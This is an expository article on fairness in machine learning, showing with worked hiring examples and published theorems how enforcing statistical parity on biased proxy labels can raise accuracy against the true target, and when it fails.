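# When enforcing statistical parity on biased labels makes predictions more accurate

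## True targets, proxy targets and statistical parity

Statistical parity requires a predictor to select members of different groups at the same rate. An employer who meets it, for example, interviews the same share of applicants from each group. Machine learning researchers study it mainly as a standard of fairness, and most expect it to reduce accuracy. That expectation rests on the assumption that the labels, the recorded outcomes used to train and score the predictor, are correct. If the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, a predictor that satisfies statistical parity can match the facts more often even though it matches the labels less often.

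### The true target and the proxy target

Suppose a firm wants software to screen job applicants. The firm cares whether an applicant can do the work. This is the true target, Y, which equals 1 for an applicant who can and 0 for one who cannot. The firm has no record of Y, so the software learns from the ratings, "suitable" or "unsuitable", that managers gave to past applicants. The rating is the proxy target, Ỹ.

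Proxy targets are common. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan list arrests as a measure of crime, sales as a measure of job performance and grades as a measure of academic success. They point out that a firm that identifies good employees by their performance reviews inherits its managers' biases. Errors in the target are worse than errors elsewhere in the data because the target is what the model learns to predict. Some targets can be observed directly, such as whether a defendant appeared for trial, but according to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), a paper on fairness interventions and positive action, most target variables are simple proxies that happened to be available.

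Suppose 1,000 people apply from group A and 1,000 from group B, so that B's share of the population, r, is one half. The software's inputs are each applicant's group and whether the applicant holds a trade certificate. Half of each group holds one. In both groups, 80% of certificate holders and 20% of the others can do the job.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the target. The optimal predictor for a target is the rule with the highest possible accuracy given the features, and it predicts positive whenever a positive is more likely than not:

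h*(x) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | x) > 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

For applicants with features x, a prediction of 1 is right with probability P(Y = 1 | x) and a prediction of 0 is right with probability 1 − P(Y = 1 | x). The best rule, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, predicts whichever label is more probable. This rule is an ideal that may not be attainable in practice. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, notes that a finite sample may be too small to estimate these probabilities reliably when there are many features.

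In the example, the optimal predictor selects every certificate holder and nobody else, and is right for 80% of applicants. The other 20% is the residual error, δ. More records of the same kind would not reduce it, because the certificate does not fully determine who can do the job.

### Label bias and three different gaps

Now suppose the managers are unfair to group B. They correctly rate everyone in A and everyone in B who cannot do the job, but they mark 40% of B's competent applicants as unsuitable. This is label bias, and the 40% is the flip rate, ν. The set-up follows a model from *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019), which uses the example of a résumé-scoring system that learns from a biased hiring manager's past scores.

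The rule of selecting all certificate holders still has a true accuracy of 80%, but its proxy accuracy, the share of predictions that match the ratings, is 74%. The proxy accuracy is six points lower because the managers' mistakes count against the rule.

What would software that fits the ratings perfectly do instead? Only a fraction 1 − ν of B's competent applicants keep their positive label, so for a member of B

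P(Ỹ = 1 | x) = (1 − ν) × P(Y = 1 | x).

The optimal predictor for the ratings accepts a person only if this product exceeds one half. For group B, this means P(Y = 1 | x) must exceed 1 / (2(1 − ν)), which is 83% when ν is 0.4. The threshold for group A stays at 50%. Certificate holders in group B, at 80%, are just below their group's threshold, so the software rejects everyone in group B.

With a flip rate of 0.3, the bar for B would be 71%. Certificate holders would clear it, so the software would make the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. Label bias makes these decisions worse only when it moves the probability of a positive label across one-half for some kind of applicant.

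It is easy to run together three disparities here:

- **In the true target.** Half of each group can do the job, so the true gap is zero.
- **In the recorded labels.** Managers rated 50% of A suitable and 30% of B, a gap of 20 points.
- **In the decisions.** The software selects 50% of A and none of B, a gap of 50 points.

The size of one gap does not determine the size of another. At a flip rate of 0.3, the gap in the labels is still 15 points, but there is no gap in decisions. The firm also cannot work out the true gap from its files, because it would see the same ratings if the managers were fair and fewer members of B could do the job.

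A true gap between groups can still result from injustice. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, where accurate data record objectionable social arrangements. If group B had worse schools, fewer of its members might be able to do the job, and the ratings could reflect that accurately. Changing the ratings would then be the wrong remedy, even if justice required a different one.

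### Sampling bias

Training data can also be misleading when every label is correct. Sampling bias means that some kinds of people are missing from the data. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, because those it turned away had no chance to repay or default. The retention rate, β, is the chance that a person of a given kind stays in the data.

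Much depends on whether positive and negative examples go missing from the data at different rates. Blum and Stangl describe a case in which, among the members of group B whom the optimal predictor would select, true positives outnumber true negatives by two to one. If only a third of B's positives stay in the data, along with all its negatives, then negatives outnumber positives among these members by three to two, and the rule that best fits the remaining data rejects everyone in B.

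Losing people from the data regardless of their label is less harmful than label bias. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of the disadvantaged group regardless of label in seven datasets and, in separate runs, flipped the group's positive labels. They concluded that the literature overemphasises underrepresentation and that label bias matters more. This makes sense because removing the same share of positives and negatives leaves the group's proportion of positives unchanged, though that proportion is hard to estimate if very few people remain.

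### Which constraints use a label

A predictor's selection rate in a group is the share of that group that it marks positive. For a predictor h, statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires

P(h = 1 | A) = P(h = 1 | B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who are in fact positive have the same chance of selection in either group:

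P(h = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(h = 1 | Y = 1, B).

Equalised odds adds the same condition for Y = 0, which makes the false positive rates equal as well.

The formula for statistical parity contains no label, so the firm can check it by counting the people the software selected from each group. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason it is widely used in practice. They cite the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose framework for assessing discrimination in profiling calls for an equivalent test. The other two constraints need a label for every person, so a firm without Y will use Ỹ instead.

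The substitution can change the verdict. Here is the rule that selects all certificate holders, measured both ways:

| | Against competence: A | Against competence: B | Against ratings: A | Against ratings: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 37% |

The true positive rate in B stays the same because the managers underrated the same proportion of competent applicants with certificates as without. If they had underrated a larger share of one group than the other, that rate would have changed too. The false positive rate rises because 160 competent certificate holders whom the software selected are now labelled negative. An auditor who checked for equalised odds against the ratings would conclude that the best possible rule favours group B.

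A short identity explains the conflict. If p is a group's share of positives, then

selection rate = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate).

Bargh and colleagues derive from this that a predictor can satisfy both statistical parity and equalised odds only if p is the same in both groups, or if the predictor's true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it no better than chance. The groups have equal shares of competent people but unequal shares of good ratings, so no rule that does better than chance can satisfy both criteria on the ratings. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) warns against the converse mistake of assuming that decisions that are fair with respect to an error-prone proxy must also be fair with respect to the variable of interest.

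### Why a constraint costs accuracy only on the optimised target

Suppose the firm looks for the rule that best fits the ratings, first among all rules and then only among those that satisfy statistical parity. The rule it finds in the second search was also available in the first, so it cannot fit the ratings better than the rule found in the first.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, expressed this as a curve showing the smallest possible loss of performance at each level of fairness. The curve never falls as the required level of fairness rises, and it stays at zero up to the level that the unconstrained optimum already has. A constraint can therefore leave the best attainable performance on the whole population unchanged, but it cannot improve it. With a small training sample, a constraint may still help on the same target by discouraging overfitting,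 a possibility that Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) mention in their review of earlier work in *Unlocking Fairness*.

According to Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, the most accurate classifier under statistical parity still compares a probability with a threshold, but the threshold rises above one half for one group and falls below it for the other. The smaller group's threshold moves further. Each move makes some predictions worse, as measured on the target used to obtain the probabilities.

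This does not determine what happens to accuracy on a different target. The tallest person in the district may well be heavier than the tallest person in the city. Similarly, the rule that best fits the ratings under statistical parity may match competence better or worse than the rule that best fits them without it, since neither rule was chosen for its fit to competence. No rule can have a higher true accuracy than h*, so if the unconstrained optimum for the ratings already coincides with h*, as it does at a flip rate of 0.3, statistical parity cannot improve true accuracy.

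### The trade-off and the papers of 2019

The usual finding is that fairness and accuracy conflict. Hardt and colleagues argued that demographic parity often "cripples" a predictor's usefulness, because if the target differs between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Their example was loan default, where the label is the actual outcome. Sharma and colleagues still call the trade-off inherent, and *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, describes it as the field's prevailing assumption. The study also cites newer work in which fairness and accuracy rose together, in some cases by accounting for bias in existing data.

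In 2019, Wick and colleagues noticed that researchers in their field cited label bias as a reason to build fair predictors, but then measured the accuracy of those predictors against the biased labels. They simulated data with both biased and unbiased labels. The same year, Blum and Stangl proved that some fairness constraints can allow a learner trained on biased data to recover the optimal predictor of the true target.

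Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, showed that a fair classifier that loses accuracy on the given data is optimal for some other, "ideal" distribution of the data. The theorem proves that at least one such distribution exists, but it gives no reason to think that the actual population follows one. They also assume that the labels are correct and that the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group, and their constraint is equal opportunity rather than statistical parity.

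The choice of evaluation labels can reverse a finding. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports tests of models that outline objects in pictures, scored by how much their outlines overlap with the labelled ones. On a set of face photographs, as label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured on the corrupted labels but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured on clean ones.

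The question for statistical parity can now take an exact form. Let h̃ be the predictor with the highest proxy accuracy, P(h = Ỹ), among all predictors, and let h̃ₛₚ be the one with the highest proxy accuracy among those with equal selection rates. Under what conditions is

P(h̃ₛₚ = Y) > P(h̃ = Y)?

The best outcome is recovery, where h̃ₛₚ equals h*, the optimal predictor of the true target. The inequality can also hold when the constraint removes only part of the error that the biased labels introduced.

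## A worked example in which parity raises true accuracy

Two groups and two kinds of file are enough to satisfy the inequality. This invented example follows Blum and Stangl's model, as does the one with trade certificates.

As before, 1,000 people apply from each group. Half of each group has a strong file and half a weak one. Everyone with a strong file is qualified and nobody else is, so there is no residual error. The managers rate everyone in group A correctly. In group B they rate a qualified applicant unsuitable with probability 0.6 and rate every unqualified applicant correctly. The software's inputs are the file and the group.

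| Applicants | Number | Qualified | Rated suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong file | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| A, weak file | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| B, strong file | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| B, weak file | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The table treats 0.6 as an exact share and so leaves out sampling error. Blum and Stangl do the same by assuming unlimited data.

### Fitting the ratings without a constraint

The optimal predictor of the ratings predicts the more common rating for each kind of applicant. That rating is obvious in three of the four rows. In the fourth, B's strong files, only 200 of 500 (40%) are rated "suitable", so the best prediction for all of them is "unsuitable". The software therefore selects the strong files in A and nobody in B, giving selection rates of 50% and 0%.

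The software's predictions match the managers' ratings for everyone except the 200 people in B whom the managers rated suitable, so its proxy accuracy is 90%. Its true accuracy, measured against competence, is 75%, because it is wrong about all 500 qualified people in B. It therefore misses more of B's qualified applicants than the managers whose ratings it was trained on, who overlooked 60% of them.

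Collecting more ratings would not help, because the share of B's strong files rated suitable would stay at 40%. The usual check, testing the software on ratings it did not see in training, would not help either, because those ratings come from the same managers and the test would again show an accuracy of 90%.

### Fitting the ratings under statistical parity

Now suppose the software must select the same share, s, of each group. Only s is left to choose, because for any s the software fits the ratings best by taking strong files before weak ones. This order is best even in B, where 40% of the strong files are rated suitable and none of the weak ones are.

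If s is at most one half, the software selects 1,000s strong files from each group, by lot if need be. In A it disagrees with the ratings about the strong files that it leaves out, which number 500 − 1,000s. In B it disagrees about 60% of the strong files it selects and 40% of those it leaves out, which comes to 200 + 200s. Altogether

disagreements with the ratings = 700 − 800s.

The number of disagreements falls from 700 when the software selects nobody to 300 when it selects half of each group. After that, only weak files remain, and none of them is rated suitable, so each further selection adds a disagreement. Proxy accuracy is 75% when the software selects 25% of each group, 85% at 50% and 60% at 75%. The best predictor under parity therefore selects the half of each group with strong files.

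| | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Proxy accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the ratings | 50% | 0% | 90% | 75% |
| Best fit under parity | 50% | 50% | 85% | 100% |

Parity lowers accuracy by 5 points when measured against the managers' ratings but raises it by 25 points when measured against actual competence. The constrained software's predictions differ from the ratings for 300 people, exactly the 300 whom the managers misjudged. A firm that had only the ratings would see the 5-point loss and might well drop the constraint. Wick and colleagues noticed researchers making the same mistake of evaluating accuracy against biased labels.

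The gain depends on those 300 people really being qualified, which the ratings alone cannot show. If the managers had judged them correctly, the true accuracies would be 90% without parity and 85% with it.

### Why A's labels raise B's selection rate

Under parity, the software cannot select another person from B without selecting another from A. Strong files from A are always rated suitable, so selecting one more gains one correct prediction. Strong files from B are rated suitable with probability 0.4, so selecting one more gains a correct prediction 0.4 of the time and loses one otherwise, an average loss of 0.2. Each pair therefore gains 0.8 correct predictions on average, so the software keeps adding pairs until the strong files run out.

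The software could still reject everyone in B, but it would then have to reject everyone in A too. That would remove 100 disagreements with the ratings in B and add 500 in A. Blum and Stangl use the same reasoning to explain why equal opportunity works in their model.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, describe this as a coupling between the groups. They prove that without a fairness constraint, a firm that underestimates how many people in B are qualified becomes stricter with B but does not change its decisions about A. With a constraint, the decisions about each group depend on the data for both.

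The threshold rule from Sharma and colleagues gives the same result. Because the groups are the same size, their thresholds move equally far in opposite directions. For B's strong files to pass, B's threshold has to fall from 50% to 40% or lower, which raises A's to at least 60%. The higher threshold does no harm in A, where the strong files have a 100% chance of a suitable rating. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains that group size matters because smaller shifts preserve more accuracy.

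Group sizes matter here because A's gains have to outweigh B's losses. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves a general condition for recovery under parity, which reduces to 1 − 2rν > 0 when there is no residual error and nobody is missing from the data. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.4, which is the average gain per person in the pair.

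Recovery also requires that the right rule satisfy parity in the biased data. It does so here because flipping labels changes neither the files nor the size of the groups. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) shows this for label bias in general. Blum and Stangl considered parity inadequate in their models, but their worked counterexample involves people missing from the data. When half of B's qualified people are missing, the right rule selects half of A but only a third of those who remain in B, so it violates parity.

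One objection to the example is that if a strong file means the same thing in both groups, the firm could train the software on A alone and apply it to everyone. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that biased data would then not be much of a problem, so they let the best rule differ between the groups.

The example still works with that change. Suppose the qualified half of A are the people with a diploma, and the qualified half of B are those who finished an apprenticeship. Suppose also that in each group, half of the diploma holders and half of the others finished an apprenticeship. A rule learned from A would select B's diploma holders, only half of whom are qualified, so its true accuracy over both groups would be 75%. Under parity, the software must select half of B because A's data lead it to select half of A, and it uses B's own ratings to choose which half. In B, 40% of the people who finished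 an apprenticeship have a suitable rating and nobody else does, so the software selects everyone who finished one, and its true accuracy is 100%.

### A flip rate of 0.4

If the managers in the example with strong and weak files misjudge 40% of B's qualified applicants instead of 60%, then 300 of B's 500 strong files have a suitable rating. That is a majority, so the software selects all 500 even without a parity constraint. It selects 50% of each group, and its true accuracy is 100%. Enforcing parity changes nothing, because the best fit to the ratings already satisfies it.

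The unconstrained software has a proxy accuracy of 90% at a flip rate of 0.4, the same as at 0.6. At 0.4, it selects B's strong files, so its predictions differ from the 200 unsuitable ratings among them. At 0.6, it rejects those files, so its predictions differ from the 200 suitable ratings. The firm would see the same score in both cases, although the software classifies everyone correctly at 0.4 and every qualified person in B incorrectly at 0.6.

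Even heavier bias raises proxy accuracy. At a flip rate of 0.8, only 100 of B's strong files are rated suitable, so software that rejects all of B's strong files has a proxy accuracy of 95%, though its true accuracy is still 75%.

As with the certificates, parity can help only if the bias changes a decision. Here the software makes the same decision about all of B's strong files, and that decision changes when the flip rate passes one half.

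### When the software cannot tell the groups apart

If the flip rate is 0.6 again but the group is removed from the software's inputs, the software can no longer treat B's strong files differently from A's. Of the 1,000 strong files, 70% have a suitable rating (all 500 from A and 200 from B), so the software selects every strong file. Its true accuracy is 100% and its proxy accuracy is 85%, the same as under parity, so adding the constraint would make no difference.

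The software could therefore make the original error only by using a separate rule for B. Hiding the group prevents the error here, but only because a strong file means the same thing in both groups. In the version with diplomas and apprenticeships, software that could not see the group would have a true accuracy of 75%, because it could not tell which qualification to look for.

Removing the group from the inputs may also fail to hide it. Blum and Stangl assume either that the predictor uses group membership or that the other features are rich enough to reveal it. Suppose each file includes a postcode from which the software can guess the applicant's group, and the guess is right for 90% of applicants in each group, however strong their files are. Of the 500 strong files with a postcode that suggests B, 450 come from B and 50 from A. Only 230 of them (46%) have a suitable rating, so the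 software rejects all 500. Its true accuracy falls back to 75%, and the qualified people it rejects now include 50 from A. In this example, the postcode lowers true accuracy when the guess is right more than five times in six. If the firm knows which group its past applicants belonged to and imposes parity during training, the software again selects every strong file.

Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they flipped the disadvantaged group's positive labels. They trained models on features other than group membership and tested them on the original labels. They also measured how well those features predicted group membership, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In Adult, a dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the score for gender was 0.93. Flipping all of the women's positive labels widened the gap in true positive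 rates between men and women from 8 points to 55. In two datasets with scores below 0.7, Compas (reoffending) and Folktables (employment), flipping all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels had no statistically significant effect on the gap between ethnic groups.

Biased labels can do harm even when the gap between groups stays stable. In Folktables, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell too. If a model cannot distinguish the groups, biased labels in one group can lead it to reject qualified people in both.

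### Files with many grades

Ceccon and colleagues also found effects at flip rates far below 50%. In the Adult dataset, flipping 20% of the women's positive labels widened the gap from 8 points to 21. In the example with two kinds of file, a 20% flip rate changes no decisions.

The example gives this result because everyone in B with a strong file has the same chance of a suitable rating. In real data people's chances vary, and even slight bias pushes some of those chances below the threshold. A modified example replaces the two kinds of file with a score q, spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. An applicant with score q is qualified with probability q. The best rule for the true target selects everyone with a score above 0.5 and has a true accuracy of 75%.

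Without a constraint, the software selects people in A with scores above 0.5 and people in B with scores above 1 / (2(1 − ν)), if there are any. Under parity it uses the same cutoff for both groups, since their scores have the same distribution. Selecting one more person with score q from each group changes the expected number of correct predictions, measured against the ratings, by

(2q − 1) + (2(1 − ν)q − 1).

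This is positive when q is greater than 1 / (2 − ν), which is therefore the common cutoff.

| Flip rate | Cutoffs in A and B without parity | Common cutoff under parity | True accuracy without parity | True accuracy under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 and 0.63 | 0.56 | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 and 0.83 | 0.63 | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 and nobody selected | 0.71 | 62.5% | 70.4% |

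Parity now helps at every flip rate in the table, though at 0.2 the gain is only half a percentage point. It never restores all the lost accuracy, because the common cutoff is always above 0.5, which is too strict for both groups. At a flip rate of 0.6, accuracy in B rises from 50% to 70.4%, while accuracy in A falls from 75% to 70.4%. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that this happens more generally. When a firm underestimates, by a constant factor, B's chances of being qualified, parity still equalises the true selection rates, but the cutoffs for both groups are at least as high as they would be with correct data.

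They also tested this on American credit scores, treating the recorded repayment rates as correct and lowering the rates for Black applicants in the training data. Without a constraint, the lender's most profitable rule excluded all Black applicants even when the bias was fairly low. Parity prevented this, but it raised the cutoff for white applicants, the majority, and the lender's total return fell as the bias increased.

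## Which constraints recover the true predictor, and under which bias

Parity restored all the lost accuracy in the example with strong and weak files, but only part of it when applicants had scores of every grade. Whether a constraint recovers h*, the optimal predictor of the true target, depends on the kind of bias, its severity, the group sizes and the residual error. Blum and Stangl, and separately Sharma and Deshpande, worked out conditions for recovery in the same simple model, but the two pairs disagree about statistical parity.

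### Blum and Stangl's model

In the model, h* selects the same share, p, of each group and errs with the same probability, δ, for everyone. A person h* selects is therefore truly positive with probability 1 − δ, and a person it rejects is truly positive with probability δ. The groups then have equal shares of positives, so the true gap is zero. Blum and Stangl concede that this may not be realistic everywhere, but they point to alleged crimes that occur at similar rates across groups despite very different arrest rates.

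Bias affects only group B's data, in two stages. First, a true positive stays in the data with probability β₊ and a true negative with probability β₋. Then the label of each remaining positive flips to negative with probability ν. Neither stage depends on the features, so a positive whom h* selects is as likely to be dropped or mislabeled as one whom it rejects. The learner picks the rule that best fits the recorded labels among those that satisfy the constraint on these data.

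Recovery can fail in two ways. h* may violate the constraint on the biased data, which rules it out. Or h* may satisfy the constraint, but a worse rule that also satisfies it fits the biased labels better and is chosen instead.

### Equal opportunity

Blum and Stangl prove that the best rule under equal opportunity is h* if

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − δβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₋ − δ(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

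The upper inequality means that h* fits the biased data better than rejecting everyone, and the lower one means that it fits better than selecting everyone. In both, the term multiplied by 1 − r comes from group A and is always positive, while the term multiplied by r comes from group B and can be negative. If B is at most a quarter of the population and δ is below one third, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is, provided that some of B's positives remain in the data with their positive labels.

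The proof first shows that h* satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. As with the trade certificates, the true positive rate in B stays the same because the bias affects the same share of the positives h* selects as of those it rejects.

The next step excludes rules that make both kinds of mistake within a group, rejecting some people whom h* selects and selecting some whom h* rejects. Suppose δ is 0.2. Then four people whom h* rejects include 0.8 true positives on average, the same as one person whom h* selects. If the rule selects that one person instead of the four, its true positive rate stays the same and it selects three fewer true negatives on average. Flipped labels don't change this comparison, because equally many positives enter and leave the selection. The exchange therefore improves the fit to the biased data, and we can repeat it until only one kind of mistake is left.

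The remaining rules are either too strict or too lenient, and equal opportunity makes them equally so in both groups. Their disagreement with the recorded labels changes linearly as the rule moves away from h*, so the best fit must be at an endpoint, which is h*, rejecting everyone or selecting everyone. If both inequalities hold, h* fits best. Blum and Stangl add that if either fails, h* does not, so the conditions cannot be loosened.

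Equal opportunity also copes with flips and missing people together, a combination that can defeat the authors' other remedy, reweighting the data.

### Why equalised odds fails when labels flip

In this model, missing people do not affect whether h* satisfies equalised odds. If people go missing at a rate that depends on their label but not on their features, the true and false positive rates of h* do not change. Flipped labels, however, raise the apparent false positive rate of h* in B, as they did with the trade certificates.

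In the example with strong and weak files and a flip rate of 0.6, 800 people in B are rated unsuitable, and 300 of them have strong files. Selecting everyone with a strong file therefore gives an apparent false positive rate of 37.5% in B and zero in A. Blum and Stangl use the same reasoning to show that equalised odds rules out h* at any flip rate above zero when there is no residual error.

Equalised odds excludes h*, so the best fit under it is a different rule. In the example, that rule selects all the strong files in both groups and a random 37.5% of A's weak ones, which makes A's false positive rate match B's. Its true accuracy is 90.6%, below the 100% under parity but well above the 75% without a constraint. A constraint that cannot recover h* may therefore still be worth using.

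### Bias that keeps each group's ranking

Sharma and Deshpande took a different route to the same theorem, which also gave them one for parity. Take members of B who share the same features, and let q be their chance of being truly positive. Among those who remain in the data, the chance of a positive label is

q̃ = (1 − ν)β₊q / (β₊q + β₋(1 − q)).

The numerator counts the positives who stay and keep their label, and the denominator counts everyone who stays. Since q̃ rises whenever q rises, the bias changes the probabilities for people in B but keeps their order. The paper shows that flipping labels in both directions also preserves the order, as long as the two flip rates within a group add up to less than one.

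Under equal opportunity, as under parity, the most accurate rule compares the label probability with a threshold for each group. The recorded and true probabilities rank the members of a group in the same order, so a threshold on one is also a threshold on the other. The constrained rule can put the cutoff in the wrong place, but it never selects a weaker candidate over a stronger one in the same group. This would no longer hold if managers underrated the strongest members of B more than the others, since that could change the ranking.

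In Blum and Stangl's model, the true probability takes only two values, δ and 1 − δ, and any cutoff between them reproduces h*. In the trade certificate example, the values are 20% and 80%, so cutoffs of 30% and 70% lead to the same decisions. To recover h*, a constraint must move B's cutoff back between the two values without moving A's outside them. Sharma and Deshpande show that equal opportunity does this if and only if the two inequalities above hold. They describe their result as a slightly stronger version of the original theorem, although Blum and Stangl had already remarked that their conditions were tight.

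For parity, let u be the value of q̃ for a member of B whom h* selects, and l its value for one whom h* rejects. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions, which they write out in terms of β₊, β₋ and ν, are equivalent to

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r(2u − 1) > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r(1 − 2l) > 0.

These conditions generalise the earlier argument about selecting one more person from each group. If the firm raises both selection rates by the same small amount, a share 1 − r of the newly selected people come from A and a share r from B. If h* would select these people, then measured against the recorded labels, each one from A adds 1 − 2δ correct predictions on average and each one from B adds 2u − 1. The upper condition means that raising the rates improves accuracy on the recorded labels while such people are left, and the lower one means that raising them further reduces it.

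### The disagreement about parity

Flips alone leave selection rates unchanged, so h* still satisfies parity, and the only remaining danger is that another rule fits the ratings better. Blum and Stangl say only that parity has similar limitations under flips to those it has when people are missing, but this is not true of flips alone.

Sharma and Deshpande's conditions show when that happens. If nobody is missing, β₊ and β₋ are both 1, so u = (1 − ν)(1 − δ) and l = (1 − ν)δ. The lower condition becomes 1 − 2δ + 2rδν > 0, which always holds when δ is below one half. The upper one becomes

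(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[2(1 − ν)(1 − δ) − 1] > 0,

which simplifies to

1 − 2δ > 2r(1 − δ)ν.

Setting β₊ = β₋ = 1 in the conditions for equal opportunity gives the same inequality, so with flips alone, parity and equal opportunity recover h* in the same cases. This is because both groups contain the same mix of good and poor prospects. If a rule selects the good prospects first in each group, its selection rates are equal exactly when its true positive rates are equal.

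The inequality also shows how much a constraint helps. Without one, the software decides correctly about B as long as u is above one half, which means that the flip rate must be below

ν₀ = (1 − 2δ) / (2(1 − δ)).

With either constraint, the limit is ν₀ / r. The constraint therefore multiplies the tolerable flip rate by 1/r, which doubles it when the groups are equal in size and quadruples it when B is a quarter of the population. The table gives the flip rates below which the software recovers h*. "Any" means any rate below 100%.

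| Residual error | No constraint | Constraint, B is 25% | Constraint, B is 50% | Constraint, B is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | any | any | 56% |
| 0.1 | 44% | any | 89% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 38% | any | 75% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 29% | any | 57% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 67% | 33% | 19% |

The example with trade certificates had a residual error of 0.2, groups of equal size and a flip rate of 0.4. That flip rate is just above the limit without a constraint, so the software rejected everyone in B, and its true accuracy was 65%. With a constraint, the limit rises to 0.75, far above the example's flip rate. Under parity the software selects all certificate holders again, and its true accuracy returns to 80%, the highest that the features allow.

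### When parity makes everyone worse off

This example again has strong and weak files, no residual error and a flip rate of 0.6, but B now makes up 90% of the applicants. Of 10,000 applicants, 1,000 are in A and 9,000 are in B. A has 500 strong files, all rated suitable. B has 4,500 strong files, of which 1,800 are rated suitable.

The correct rule, which selects every strong file, still satisfies parity, but it contradicts the 2,700 unsuitable ratings among B's strong files. Rejecting everyone also satisfies parity and contradicts only 2,300 ratings (the 500 suitable ones in A and the 1,800 in B), so the software rejects everyone.

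| Rule | Proxy accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Select all strong files (h*) | 73% | 100% |
| Select A's strong files only (best fit without a constraint) | 82% | 55% |
| Reject everyone (best fit under parity) | 77% | 50% |

Parity lowers true accuracy from 55% to 50%. Nobody in B gains, and 500 qualified people in A lose their places. Equal opportunity has the same effect, because rejecting everyone gives both groups a true positive rate of zero. Both constraints link the predictions for the two groups. In the example with equal groups, this let A's correct labels improve the predictions for B, but here it lets B's wrong labels worsen the predictions for A. With this flip rate and no residual error, this reversal occurs when B exceeds 83% of the population.

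This outcome can also occur when the disadvantaged group is a minority. Suppose B is 30% of the population, h* selects half of each group, the residual error is 0.4 and the flip rate is 0.6. Then 1 − 2δ is 0.2, slightly less than 2r(1 − δ)ν, which is 0.216. Without a constraint, the software follows h* in A and rejects everyone in B, with a true accuracy of 57%. Under parity it rejects everyone, with a true accuracy of 50%. When the features predict poorly, following h* in A gains so little accuracy that even a minority's biased labels can outweigh the gain.

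### Uneven errors and borderline cases

Real applicants do not divide into two kinds with the same residual error, so Sharma and Deshpande let the error vary from person to person, up to a limit δ below one half. They prove that the inequalities for equal opportunity, with δ now denoting this limit, are still sufficient for recovery.

This extension requires h* to satisfy equal opportunity on the correct data. The authors infer that it does from the groups' equal selection rates and equal shares of positives, but this does not follow. Suppose h* selects half of each group and is right about everyone in B, but in A is right about only 80% of those it selects and 80% of those it rejects. Half of each group is then positive, yet h* selects all of B's positives and only 80% of A's. A search restricted to rules that satisfy equal opportunity would therefore exclude h* even if every label were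 correct.

Parity does not have this problem, because h* selects half of each group regardless of where its errors fall. When flips are the only bias, the argument about raising both selection rates also still holds. Each person h* selects contributes at least as much as when errors are equal, so parity recovers h* whenever 1 − 2δ > 2r(1 − δ)ν holds for the largest error in either group.

The limit is hard to meet in practice. If some applicants are as likely to be qualified as not, δ is close to one half, and hardly any bias satisfies the inequality. Sharma and Deshpande deal with this by comparing the constrained rule with a predictor that may abstain. Abstaining adds a loss of δ per person, less than a guess would. The best such predictor predicts yes when the true probability is at least 1 − δ, predicts no when it is at most δ, and abstains in between. If this predictor satisfies equal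 opportunity among the people for whom it makes a prediction, and the same two inequalities hold, then the best rule under equal opportunity on the biased data makes the same predictions for those people. The theorem holds for any distribution of features.

In the earlier example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, equal groups and a flip rate of 0.4, the inequality holds for any δ below 0.375. The constrained rule is therefore guaranteed to be right when it rejects people with scores below 0.375 and selects those above 0.625, so all its mistakes lie in between. Its cutoff is exactly 0.625, so the guarantee could not be stronger on that side, and the rule wrongly rejects the one applicant in eight who scores from 0.5 to 0.625.

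The two constraints can also have different effects when scores are graded and the groups differ. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that if B's share of qualified people is low enough, a small amount of label bias raises B's cutoff more under parity than under equal opportunity. They found this pattern in the American credit scores, where 34% of Black applicants and 76% of white applicants had repaid. As the bias grew, a lender using equal opportunity raised its cutoffs less than one using parity.

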